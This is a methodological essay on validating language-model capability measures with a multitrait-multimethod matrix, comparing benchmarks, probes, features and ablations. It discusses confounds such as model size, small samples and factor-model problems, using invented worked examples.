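A correlation needs a set of cases, each with a score on both measures. Campbell and Fiske used people as cases. Their matrix of trainee psychologists covered 124 students, so each correlation summarized up to 124 pairs of scores. With language models, the cases can be whole models, test items given to one model, or components inside one model. Two methods may agree over one kind of case and disagree over another, so researchers have to choose the kind of case before they fill in a matrix.

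### Models, items and components

Correlating scores across models is closest to the original design, which correlated them across people. A high convergent correlation for subject-verb agreement means that models with more accurate number probes also tend to choose the right verb more often. It doesn't show that any of these models uses the information the probe detects, because each score is an average over many sentences. And if all the models are equally good at agreement, there is no variation to correlate, even if the measures are sound.

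When the cases are items, the researcher scores each sentence separately for a single model. The benchmark score is the agreement gap for that sentence, the probe score is how strongly the probe favors the correct number, and the ablation score is the change in the gap. A high correlation between benchmark and probe scores would mean that the model tends to go wrong on the same sentences as the probe. This is closer to what people usually want from a probe, but it is still only an association, and it doesn't show which models are better.

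Correlating scores across items makes the rest of the matrix harder to fill, because an arithmetic question has no geography score. One way around this is to use items that involve two capabilities at once, such as "the keys to the cabinet were", where the verb has to show both number and tense.

Some items are also harder than others, which can make unrelated measurements agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. Part of the correlation is automatic, because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome. The models may also share training data, and some questions may mislead all of them.

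The third option is to correlate scores across components. A researcher could score every attention head by how well a probe reads the subject's number from its output, and by how much worse the model does at subject-verb agreement when the head is ablated. A high correlation across heads means that the two methods pick out the same parts of the model. Each head can have a score for every capability, so the cross correlations are easy to obtain. However, the benchmark can't be included, because it scores the model as a whole. A high correlation also doesn't show that the model is good at the task, since both methods can correctly locate the parts behind a weak performance. Ablation scores for unrelated capabilities may also correlate because some parts matter for everything, like the early feedforward layer that Yao and colleagues left out of their analysis.

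### An example in which models and items disagree

Suppose that four models each see the same 100 sentences, and that a researcher trains a number probe on each model.

| Model | Sentences where the model chooses the right verb | Sentences where the probe is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 80 |
| D | 90 | 85 |

The two scores correlate at 0.99 across the four models. We can also sort model C's 100 sentences by whether the model and the probe were each right.

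| Model C | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verb right | 60 | 20 |
| Verb wrong | 20 | 0 |

With right scored as 1 and wrong as 0, the correlation across sentences is:

r = (60 × 0 − 20 × 20) / √(80 × 20 × 80 × 20) = −0.25

If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the model and the probe would fail together on about four sentences, but they never do. Perhaps the model tends to fail on long sentences and the probe on unusual nouns, and the long sentences in this set happen to have common nouns. Long sentences and unusual nouns both cause fewer errors in larger models, so the averages rise together.

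The probe would therefore be useful for ranking these four models but not for predicting which of model C's answers are wrong. Conversely, if all four models scored 80 on both measures, the correlation across models would be undefined, even if the probe failed on exactly the sentences where each model failed.

### Too few independent models

A benchmark needs only a model's answers, but probes, features and ablations need its activations. The public can often use closed models through chatbots while their weights stay hidden (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*). Outside researchers can't probe those models, so a public matrix that includes internal methods has to rely on open models.

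There seem to be plenty of models to correlate across. Laufer and colleagues analyzed 1.86 million on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, but many are related. One IBM model, granite-3.1, had 146 descendants. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of how ancestry predicts performance, lists 143 models in the family of a single Qwen checkpoint. Near-copies tend to have similar scores by every method. A correlation across two such families could therefore have hundreds of data points but amount to a comparison between two ancestors, and the usual confidence intervals would be too narrow.

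Even models without a common ancestor resemble one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, this happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guesses. Sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies and architectures. Keeping one model per family is therefore sensible, but it doesn't make the cases fully independent.

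Kearns doubts whether language models form a population in the way people do. Developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the available models change quickly. A correlation found on one year's leaderboard may not hold the next year. Unlike people, models also have a known design parameter, their size, that strongly affects most of their scores.

### Size as a common cause

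Larger models usually do better on benchmarks, and their probes do better too. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families to detect things like false statements and harmful requests, measuring error as 1 minus the AUC. For false statements, the error fell from 0.18 in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 in one with 72 billion. Each doubling in size cut the error by about 14 percent. The other four families also improved with size, some faster and some more slowly.

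An arithmetic probe may therefore correlate with a geography benchmark just because both scores rise with size. The partial correlation estimates what remains between two scores, x and y, among models of the same size, z:

r(xy, z fixed) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose that an arithmetic probe and an arithmetic benchmark correlate 0.70 with each other, and that each correlates 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. If size were their only connection, they would be expected to correlate 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Most of the 0.70 is therefore what size alone would produce:

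(0.70 − 0.64) / √(0.36 × 0.36) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

The partial correlation is sensitive to the correlations with size. If they were 0.75 instead of 0.80, it would be 0.31. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale, because two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of data.

Controlling for size can also remove too much. If larger models really are better at arithmetic and both methods detect this, some of the agreement due to size is valid. The partial correlation discards that agreement and measures only whether the methods agree about differences between models of equal size.

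Campbell and Fiske's comparison of convergent with cross correlations gives some protection against the effect of model size, since size raises both, but it doesn't raise them equally. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of size explains 81 percent of the variance in factual knowledge recalled from memory (a correlation of about 0.90), but only about 50 percent for linguistic competence (about 0.71). If two methods both had these correlations with size and nothing else in common, their knowledge scores would correlate 0.81 with each other, while knowledge by one method and language by the other would correlate about 0.64. Knowledge would then pass the comparison because of size alone. Comparing the correlations again after controlling for size is safer.

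Researchers could avoid differences in size by using checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training, but the amount of training then becomes the common cause of the scores. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe's accuracy on a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model rises over 14 checkpoints, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between accuracy and training step. Any other score that improves steadily during training would correlate with that probe's accuracy.

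### Early factor studies of benchmarks

Researchers have studied correlations between benchmarks across models since at least 2023, mostly with factor analysis. A factor is an unobserved variable that would account for the correlations among several scores. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly the two are linked. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for broad abilities behind many tests.

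Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Together the factors explained 82 percent of the variance, though the statistical fit was poor, as the researchers had expected with so few models. All three factors correlated with the logarithm of model size, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.49 for language modeling and 0.51 for reasoning.

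Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with far more models, 3,862 from a public leaderboard, but kept only 591 after removing near-duplicates and models that had disappeared from the site. They expected to find four abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, but that structure didn't give a usable solution. A statistical model with one general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading fitted better. The general factor explained 66 percent of the variance and correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters.

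Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal components, which are weighted sums of scores chosen to capture as much variance as possible. The first component captured nearly 80 percent of the variance across 77 models from 21 families. Within each family, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues called this component general capability, but the result doesn't show how much of it is simply scale.

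### Separating capabilities from size

Kearns addressed this problem with the largest sample of its kind, 4,395 open models scored on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and counting objects. Correlations between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. He then predicted each task score from model size and correlated the residuals. The average fell to 0.48, so size accounted for some but not most of the agreement between tasks.

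An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the explained variance. Fifteen of the 19 tasks loaded most heavily on it. Size explained 47 percent of the variation in this factor, although size was not an input to the analysis. Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a stand-in for size.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly:

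capability = w × log(size) + remainder

transformed score = loading × capability + error

The weight w measures how much a capability grows with size, and the remainder captures differences between models of equal size. The error term covers quirks of a particular task, such as confusing instructions. Kearns transformed the scores because accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, starting near the guessing rate, rising with scale and leveling off near 100 percent.

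In this model, the dominant factor gave way to three factors with 41, 36 and 14 percent of the explained variance. Transforming the scores seems to have broken up the dominant factor, because a version with transformed scores and no information about size gave almost the same split, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. Kearns instead presents the split as a benefit of including size. Size still explains between 38 and 55 percent of the variation in each of the three new factors.

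Adding size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters. But measures of absolute fit became slightly worse, though they remained good by the usual standards.

Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using the weakest 80 percent of scores on the missing task to predict the strongest 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for a method based on Ruan and colleagues' components, and 3.561 for model size alone. Both kinds of capability estimate clearly contain information beyond size. The advantage of Kearns's model over the components is less certain. Its error was lower on 12 of 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single task about sequences of events accounts for about 70 percent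 of the gap in average error.

### Benchmarks already correlate highly with one another

All of Kearns's tasks were multiple-choice, so their shared format might explain some of the remaining correlation. But Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found even higher correlations among more varied tests. He analyzed 96 configurations of recent models, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The 12 benchmarks covered academic questions, coding, long documents and simulated professional work, and the average correlation between them was 0.79. Developers had not published most parameter counts, so Zhu used release date in place of size. Date explained about half of the variation in the largest factor. The benchmarks of professional work didn't form their own factor, although several factors predicted scores slightly better than one did.

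The average correlation between different tasks was 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' study and 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. These are the same-method correlations in a matrix that uses benchmarks. An arithmetic probe that correlates 0.60 with an arithmetic benchmark could easily fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, because 0.60 is lower than the average correlation between different tasks in Kearns's data.

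Such a failure wouldn't prove the probe is invalid. The benchmarks may share a general capability, or reflect model size and training as well as method variance. They are also very reliable. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a median reliability of 0.97, partly because many had hundreds of questions. A noisy probe can't match the correlation between two such tests even if it measures the right thing.

The choice of capabilities can make the comparison more informative. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a difficult test of general knowledge, although some correlations in that table rest on as few as five models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance in ten standard benchmarks, but that scores on a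 set of visual pattern puzzles correlated only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks. The puzzle scores correlated 0.87 with another test of abstract puzzles, in a sample of only six models.

The choice of models also matters. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), seven of eight factors depend more on specialized training than on model size, and the top models on those seven have only 7 to 13 billion parameters. Sampling models of similar size but different specialties would reduce the influence of size while keeping real differences in capability that the methods can detect.

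## How is the finished matrix judged?

In an invented study of 32 open models, no two from the same family, researchers measure three capabilities (arithmetic, subject-verb agreement and factual recall) with all four methods and adjust the scores for model size. Each model has 12 scores. These give 66 correlations, of which 18 are convergent, 12 are same-method and 36 are cross.

### Applying the criteria

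The benchmark and probe scores account for 15 of the 66 correlations. As before, the figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Arithmetic, benchmark | Agreement, benchmark | Recall, benchmark | Arithmetic, probe | Agreement, probe | Recall, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, benchmark | (0.95) | | | | | |
| Agreement, benchmark | 0.48 | (0.93) | | | | |
| Recall, benchmark | 0.62 | 0.45 | (0.96) | | | |
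| Arithmetic, probe | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.36 | (0.80) | | |
| Agreement, probe | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | (0.85) | |
| Recall, probe | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.30 | (0.75) |

The convergent correlations are 0.58 for arithmetic, 0.55 for agreement and 0.41 for recall. All are well above zero, so the matrix meets the first criterion.

Each must also exceed four cross correlations. For arithmetic these are 0.24, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.38, so it passes easily, and so does agreement. Recall passes by only 0.03, because the recall probe correlates 0.38 with the arithmetic benchmark.

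The comparison with same-method correlations is harder to pass. Agreement passes again because neither its benchmark nor its probe correlates above 0.48 with another capability measured the same way. Arithmetic fails narrowly because its benchmark correlates 0.62 with the recall benchmark. Recall fails three of its four comparisons.

The fourth criterion is whether the capabilities show the same pattern of correlations in each method. Arithmetic and recall are the most closely related pair in both methods, and agreement and recall are the least. Marsh and colleagues measure this similarity with a profile similarity index, the correlation between one method's list of same-method correlations and another's. The index here is 0.98, but each list has only three entries, and two unrelated lists of three random numbers would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about one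 time in eight.

A fifth criterion is that the average same-method correlation should be similar for every method. The averages here are 0.52 for the benchmark and 0.36 for the probe, so either the benchmark has more method variance or the probe scores are noisier.

A researcher could reasonably use these numbers to defend the agreement probe. The arithmetic probe is borderline. The recall probe is somewhat related to recall, but hardly more than it is to arithmetic.

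### How capability and method produce the correlations

A simple equation shows where the three kinds of correlation come from:

score = a × capability + b × method + error

The "method" term is a model's tendency to score high on one method whatever the capability. Some models might have activations that are easy for any linear classifier to read, for instance, which would raise all their probe scores. Suppose that every score, capability and method term has a variance of 1, that any two capabilities correlate c, and that the methods are unrelated to each other and to the capabilities. Then:

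convergent correlation = a²

same-method correlation = a² × c + b²

cross correlation = a² × c

The table compares two sets of measures when c is 0.3.

| a | b | Convergent | Same-method | Cross | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Passes |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.08 | Fails the third criterion |

The failing measures contain some information about the capabilities, since 0.25 is higher than 0.08. But two scores from the same method correlate more strongly than two scores for the same capability.

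Reliability wouldn't distinguish these cases. Capability and method together account for 74 percent of the variance in both (0.49 + 0.25), so repeated measurements would correlate at 0.74 in either set.

Good measures can also fail if the capabilities themselves are closely related. The convergent correlation exceeds the same-method correlation only when

c < 1 − b²/a²

For the better measures, this limit is 0.49. The benchmark tasks in Kearns's study correlated 0.64 on average. If arithmetic, agreement and recall correlated that strongly, the same-method correlation would rise to 0.56 and the better measures would fail too. Campbell and Fiske's advice to include independent traits therefore applies here.

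The methods may not be independent either. A model that suits a linear probe, for example, probably also suits a classifier trained on sparse-autoencoder features. If two methods correlate d, the amount b² × d adds to both the convergent and the cross correlations. With the weaker measures and d = 0.6, the convergent correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.54, although the measures have not improved. The cross correlation rises by the same amount, from 0.08 to 0.37, so the difference between them doesn't change:

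convergent − cross = a² × (1 − c)

This is a good reason to rely on the difference more than on the convergent correlation. But the difference removes only bias that affects all the capabilities equally. If the probe and the features both learned from the same faulty arithmetic questions, the shared error would raise their convergent correlation for arithmetic without changing the cross correlations.

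### Correcting for unreliable scores

The standard correction for random error estimates what a correlation would be if both measures were perfectly reliable:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If two measures correlate 0.40 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the corrected value is 0.40 / √0.40 = 0.63.

To estimate a reliability, researchers can split the test items into random halves and correlate the two half-scores across models. Half a test is noisier than the whole, so they then apply the Spearman-Brown formula. For halves that correlate 0.60:

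reliability of the whole = 2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

The correction changes one result in the invented matrix: arithmetic now barely passes the third criterion. Its convergent correlation becomes 0.67, while the correlation between the arithmetic and recall benchmarks becomes 0.65. Arithmetic had failed partly because the benchmarks are so reliable that measurement error barely lowers their correlations with each other. Recall still fails because its convergent correlation rises only to 0.48, below two of its same-method correlations (0.65 and 0.57).

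The correction doesn't remove method variance, because method variance counts as reliable variance. Errors in the reliability estimates also carry over into the corrected correlation. If the reliability of 0.5 in the first example had been estimated as 0.3 by chance, the corrected correlation would have been 0.82 instead of 0.63.

A correlation that has been corrected for unreliability also needs an interval. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' reports of their own behavior with human ratings of it. For verbosity, the two correlated at 0.40. Correcting for the low reliability of the human ratings (0.31) raised the correlation to 0.71. The 95 percent interval for the uncorrected correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70, so even the direction of the relationship was uncertain.

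### Factor models and why they often fail

Statisticians can fit the trait-method equation to the whole matrix, with a separate a and b for every score, instead of comparing correlations one at a time. This is confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies the factors in advance and a program searches for the values that best reproduce the data. The fullest version, the correlated-traits, correlated-methods model, has a factor for each capability and each method, and allows correlations among the capabilities and among the methods.

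For the invented study, the statistical model has 12 capability loadings, 12 method loadings, 12 error variances, 3 correlations between capabilities and 6 between methods. The program has to estimate these 45 quantities from data on 32 AI models.

This analysis is attractive because it can in principle separate capability, method and error, but the search often fails to converge on a solution or settles on an impossible one, such as a negative variance. *Estimation problems in the block-diagonal model of the multitrait-multimethod matrix* reports estimation problems in 17 of 18 published matrices. According to Marsh and colleagues, the same happens with simulated data built to fit the model.

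One cause is that quite different explanations can produce the same correlations. The better measures above had a = 0.7, b = 0.5, capabilities that correlated 0.3 and unrelated methods. Suppose instead that a = 0.62, b = 0.59, the capabilities correlate 0.12 and the methods correlate 0.29. The convergent, same-method and cross correlations are again 0.49, 0.40 and 0.15. If every score had the same a and b, no amount of data could distinguish the two explanations. Real loadings do vary, which helps the program distinguish them, but often not enough.

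Simpler models avoid some of the trouble by making stronger assumptions.

| Model | Treatment of methods | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated traits, correlated methods | One factor per method, and the factors may correlate | Often fails to converge |
| Correlated uniqueness | No method factors, but the leftover parts of scores from one method may correlate | Counts bias shared between methods as capability |
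| One method factor fewer | One method is the reference and has no factor of its own | Defines each capability by the reference method |

The correlated uniqueness model would be risky for a matrix that includes both a probe and sparse-autoencoder features, because any bias they share would look like agreement about the capability.

When the model has one fewer method factor than methods, the choice of reference method matters a lot. If the benchmark is the reference, the arithmetic factor represents arithmetic as the benchmark measures it, and the probe's method factor contains the part of the probe's scores that the benchmark scores can't predict. This suits a researcher who wants to know how well a probe can replace a benchmark, but not one who doubts the benchmark's validity.

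In *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015) base the choice of model on whether the methods are interchangeable or structurally different. Students picked at random to rate a professor are interchangeable, while a person's own report and a parent's report are structurally different. Ten probes trained on random samples of sentences would be fairly interchangeable. A benchmark, a probe, a feature score and an ablation are structurally different, and Geiser and colleagues recommend the model with one fewer factor for methods of that kind.

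In their simulations, one of the factors became unstable more often when they gave every structurally different method its own factor and left the loadings free. The usual measures of fit often failed to show that the model was wrong. They also cite a published study of optimism in which three of the four loadings on one method factor were indistinguishable from zero. When a method factor collapses like this, that method becomes the reference by accident. A factor that the researcher calls "arithmetic" could then actually be "arithmetic on the benchmark".

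### The extended Campbell-Fiske framework

Marsh and colleagues make three changes to Campbell and Fiske's procedure, which keep the original comparisons without relying on method factors.

Researchers can begin with several indicators for every cell, where an indicator is one separate measurement, such as a single questionnaire item. A factor model then estimates what the indicators for each cell have in common. The matrix contains the correlations between these estimates, so it is already corrected for random error when researchers judge it. This factor model has no method factors and rarely fails to converge. In a study of language models, the arithmetic-probe cell might have three probes, each trained on a separate set of questions. With three indicators in each of 12 cells, every language model would need 36 measurements.

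They also turn the criteria into statistical tests. The program subtracts the average cross or same-method correlation from the average convergent correlation and gives a standard error for the difference. The third change is that they treat traits and methods equally.

Their international school survey has answers and test results from 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. It covers five traits (self-concept, intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, aspirations and achievement) in mathematics and four sciences. The 25 pairings of trait and subject give 300 correlations.

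For example, self-concept in mathematics correlated 0.51 with self-concept in physics. It correlated 0.20 with extrinsic motivation in physics, a different trait in a different subject, and 0.35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. Both differences, 0.31 and 0.16, support self-concept as a trait that carries over between subjects.

Over the whole table, the average convergent correlation was 0.43. It exceeded the average cross correlation by 0.28 and the average correlation between different traits in one subject by 0.04. The standard errors were below 0.01, so even the difference of 0.04 was statistically significant, but it is small, and for mathematics it was zero. Achievement stood out because scores in different subjects correlated between 0.68 and 0.82. Students who did well in one subject usually did well in all of them, and language-model benchmarks present much the same problem.

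The averages also give a rough breakdown of the variance:

general part = average cross

capability part = average convergent − average cross

method part = average same-method − average cross

remainder = 1 − the other three parts

In the invented matrix of benchmarks and probes, convergent correlations average 0.513, same-method correlations 0.440 and cross correlations 0.268. The general part therefore accounts for 26.8 percent of the variance, the capability part for 24.5 percent, the method part for 17.2 percent and the remainder for 31.5 percent. The general part covers differences between models that appear in every score, and the remainder includes random error.

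Such averages can hide a local failure. Here they combine a good agreement probe with a poor recall probe. According to Marsh and colleagues, standard factor models also can't detect a method that works for one trait but not another, because they assume that trait and method effects are additive. The full table is therefore worth publishing along with the averages.

### The limit set by sample size

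For moderately complex models of this kind, Marsh and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 200 cases, though they consider all such rules rough. Thirty-two language models are far too few for a factor model with 12 cells and three indicators in each. They are also few for an ordinary correlation. The usual interval comes from a transformation of r:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

95% interval for z = z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

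The researcher then converts the two ends back into correlations. For an observed correlation of 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Independent models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.18 to 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.29 to 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |

With 32 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 could reflect either a weak or a strong relationship. The uncertainty is greater if some models are related to each other.

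Campbell and Fiske's criteria compare one correlation with another, so error in either can change the result. In the full matrix, each of the 18 convergent correlations is compared with four cross correlations for the second criterion and four same-method correlations for the third, which makes 72 comparisons per criterion. Suppose the true correlations are those of the better measures: 0.49 for convergent, 0.40 for same-method and 0.15 for cross correlations. Every comparison should then succeed. But by a rough calculation for normally distributed scores, a study of 32 models would fail about two of the 72 comparisons with cross correlations by chance, and about a third of those with same-method correlations.

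A researcher who required every comparison to succeed would therefore reject good measures almost every time. Averages are more stable than individual comparisons. In the same example, the average convergent correlation exceeds the average cross correlation by 0.34, with an expected 95 percent interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.49. It exceeds the average same-method correlation by only 0.09, with an interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.27. Reliably detecting the smaller difference would take about 220 independent models. A study of 32 models can test the second criterion reasonably well, but it can settle the third only when the difference is large.

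### Working with few models

The easiest precaution is to fix the criteria before looking at the correlations. Researchers could decide, for example, that the matrix passes if the average convergent correlation exceeds the average cross correlation and the 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero. They would also write down the list of models, the rule for choosing a layer and the kind of ablation, because otherwise they could try many combinations and report the one with the best matrix. Contreras preregistered a plan, including rules for excluding models that refused too many questions, and listed every later departure from it.

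The tests also have to account for the correlations coming from the same models. Contreras used Steiger's test, which compares two correlations that share a measure. On a factor called responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated 0.53 with ratings by other language models and 0.18 with ratings by people. With only 25 models, even a difference that size had a p-value of 0.042, without any correction for multiple tests. Contreras calls the result suggestive, which seems right.

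A bootstrap is more flexible because it works for any summary of the matrix. The researcher draws 32 models at random from the original 32, allowing repeats, and recalculates all 66 correlations and the difference between their averages. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the differences forms the interval.

The bootstrap has to resample models rather than correlations, because pairs that share a model are not independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has 703 pairs built from only 38 models, so its bootstrap draws models and then rebuilds the pairs. If some models are related, the same reasoning suggests drawing whole families. Developers don't always disclose a model's ancestry, but *PhyloLM* (2024) describes a method that recovers families by comparing the tokens that models produce in the same contexts.

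*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting by 26 to 29 models, notes that its bootstrap shows only how far a result depends on the particular models in the sample. For smaller groups of related models, it uses exact permutation tests. Five models have 120 possible orderings, so if only two orderings give a correlation as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is 2/120, or about 0.017. With so few models, standard formulas would exaggerate the significance. In a larger study, researchers can shuffle probe scores only within each model family. This preserves the differences between families, so they can't produce a significant result alone.

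Another permutation test checks whether the capability labels matter. The researcher keeps the benchmark labels fixed and rearranges the three capability labels within each of the other three methods, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 versions of the matrix. If the original labels give the highest average convergent correlation of all 216, the p-value is 1/216, or about 0.005. With only the benchmark and the probe, there are six versions, and the p-value can't go below about 0.17. The test treats the 32 models as fixed, so it doesn't show whether the result would hold for other models.

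Leaving out one model family at a time is a simple way to check whether the results depend on any one family. Contreras did this for each of 17 developers, and none of the main conclusions about self-report and behavior changed. But the questionnaire's verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models, a weakness that didn't show in the overall reliability figures.

More measurements per cell also help, and they are often easier to get than more models. Contreras gave every questionnaire item to every model 30 times. For a probe, a useful repeat would involve new training sentences, since retraining on the same ones captures only part of the error. If a single measurement has reliability R, the average of k independent repeats has reliability

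kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With four repeats, a measure with a reliability of 0.5 reaches 0.8. In the earlier example of two measures that correlate 0.40, this would raise the expected correlation to 0.51. With 32 models, the interval would shift from about 0.06–0.66 to about 0.19–0.73. It would be further from zero but not much narrower, because its width depends mainly on the number of models. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

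## Has anyone built such a matrix for language models?

No published study appears to have measured several capabilities with benchmarks, probes, sparse-autoencoder features and ablations, and correlated the scores. According to *MIB*, earlier interpretability benchmarks compare methods within one class, or on particular tasks and models. Other work fills parts of the matrix. The studies that measure several capabilities use only benchmarks, and most studies that look inside models don't measure several capabilities.

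### Circuits found by different procedures

The Mechanistic Validity project, which proposes standards of evidence for interpretability, comes closest on paper with its matrix of circuits and the procedures for finding them. Each cell contains the overlap between two circuits, known as the Jaccard index, instead of a correlation:

overlap = components in both circuits / components in at least one of them

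Identical circuits have an overlap of 1, and circuits with nothing in common have an overlap of 0.

The main example is a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that do this. They relied mainly on activation patching, the same kind of swap between inputs that Yao and colleagues used for agreement. Researchers can also look for heads whose weights are suited to copying names, which doesn't require running any text. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of this circuit crosses these two procedures with two tasks, indirect object identification and greater-than, in which the model has to complete a span of years with a later year.

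| | Names, patching | Names, weights | Years, patching | Years, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, patching | | | | |
| Names, weights | about 0.61 | | | |
| Years, patching | ? | ? | | |
| Years, weights | ? | ? | ? | |

Only one of the six cells has even a rough estimate. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* gives about 0.67 for the same comparison. If both circuits have 26 heads, the two figures differ by only about one shared head. A bigger problem is that nobody has reported a systematic comparison. Researchers have used the weights mainly to check heads that patching had already found, which makes agreement more likely than between two separate searches.

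The project compared two circuits for subject-verb agreement. One was based on weights, and the other was found by edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Their overlap was about 0. Perhaps one procedure misses the important components, or several circuits can explain the same behavior.

Overlap is harder to interpret than a correlation because its value for unrelated circuits depends on their size. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. Two random sets of 26 would share about five heads, for an overlap of 0.10, while two random sets of 72 would have an overlap of about 0.33. Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* also uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

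kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here is the share of the 144 heads that both procedures classify the same way, as inside or outside the circuit. Two circuits of 26 heads that share 20 have an overlap of 0.63 and a kappa of 0.72.

### A stricter rule than the original

Mechanistic Validity requires convergent values to be highest, same-method values next, and cross values lowest. Campbell and Fiske also wanted convergent correlations to exceed the other two kinds, but they didn't require same-method correlations to exceed cross correlations.

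This extra requirement can rule out good measures. In the equation that splits a score into capability, method and error, the same-method correlation exceeds the cross correlation by b², the method variance. If the methods contributed no variance, the two correlations would be equal, and even a flawless matrix would fail the requirement.

The project is also inconsistent about which values to compare. The inequality in *Construct Validity* compares convergent values with cross values, where both the circuit and the procedure differ. But the sentence explaining it describes same-method values, where only the circuit differs. A matrix can easily pass one comparison and fail the other, as arithmetic did in the invented study.

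Mechanistic Validity's *F04 — Discriminant Validity* uses the same-method comparison and turns it into a ratio:

D = 1 − same-method correlation / convergent correlation

Values of D above 0.5 count as good discrimination and values below 0.3 as weak. The better of the two invented sets of measures had a convergent correlation of 0.49 and a same-method correlation of 0.40, so its D would be 0.18. Its discrimination would count as weak by this standard, although it satisfies the 1959 criteria.

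Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* is more clearly useful. It requires methods that rest on different kinds of evidence, so two types of ablation don't count as independent confirmation. A capability study that followed this rule couldn't count zero and mean ablation as two methods.

### The matrix for features

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of sparse-autoencoder features contains another matrix, with two autoencoders trained from different random seeds, a probe, and an analysis of the model's weights. The only filled cell records low to moderate overlap between the two autoencoders' features, which is evidence about reliability because both use the same method. The cell for comparing features with a probe is empty. Similarly, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of probing finds that researchers who use probes typically don't check them with any other method.

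The feature matrix covers only one concept at a time, so filling it in would not be enough. If a feature labeled "deception" agreed with a deception probe, both might be responding to formal language. Adding a second concept, such as sarcasm, would provide the missing comparisons between concepts.

The circuit matrix has more than one task. The project describes a script that could fill it in for three tasks and two procedures, which would give 3 convergent, 6 same-method and 6 cross values, but it reports no results from the script.

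Even a complete circuit matrix would only compare where components are located, so it couldn't include benchmark scores. Researchers could connect circuits to benchmarks by ablating each circuit and running a benchmark for every task. Mechanistic Validity sets out a table of this kind with three circuits and four tasks, but fills in only one of the 12 cells, with an 87 percent drop on the name task when the name circuit is ablated. That figure actually seems to be the circuit's faithfulness, which Wang and colleagues measured by ablating everything outside the circuit. A test of capabilities would need the rest of the table filled in, for several models.

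### Psychological scales in answers and activations

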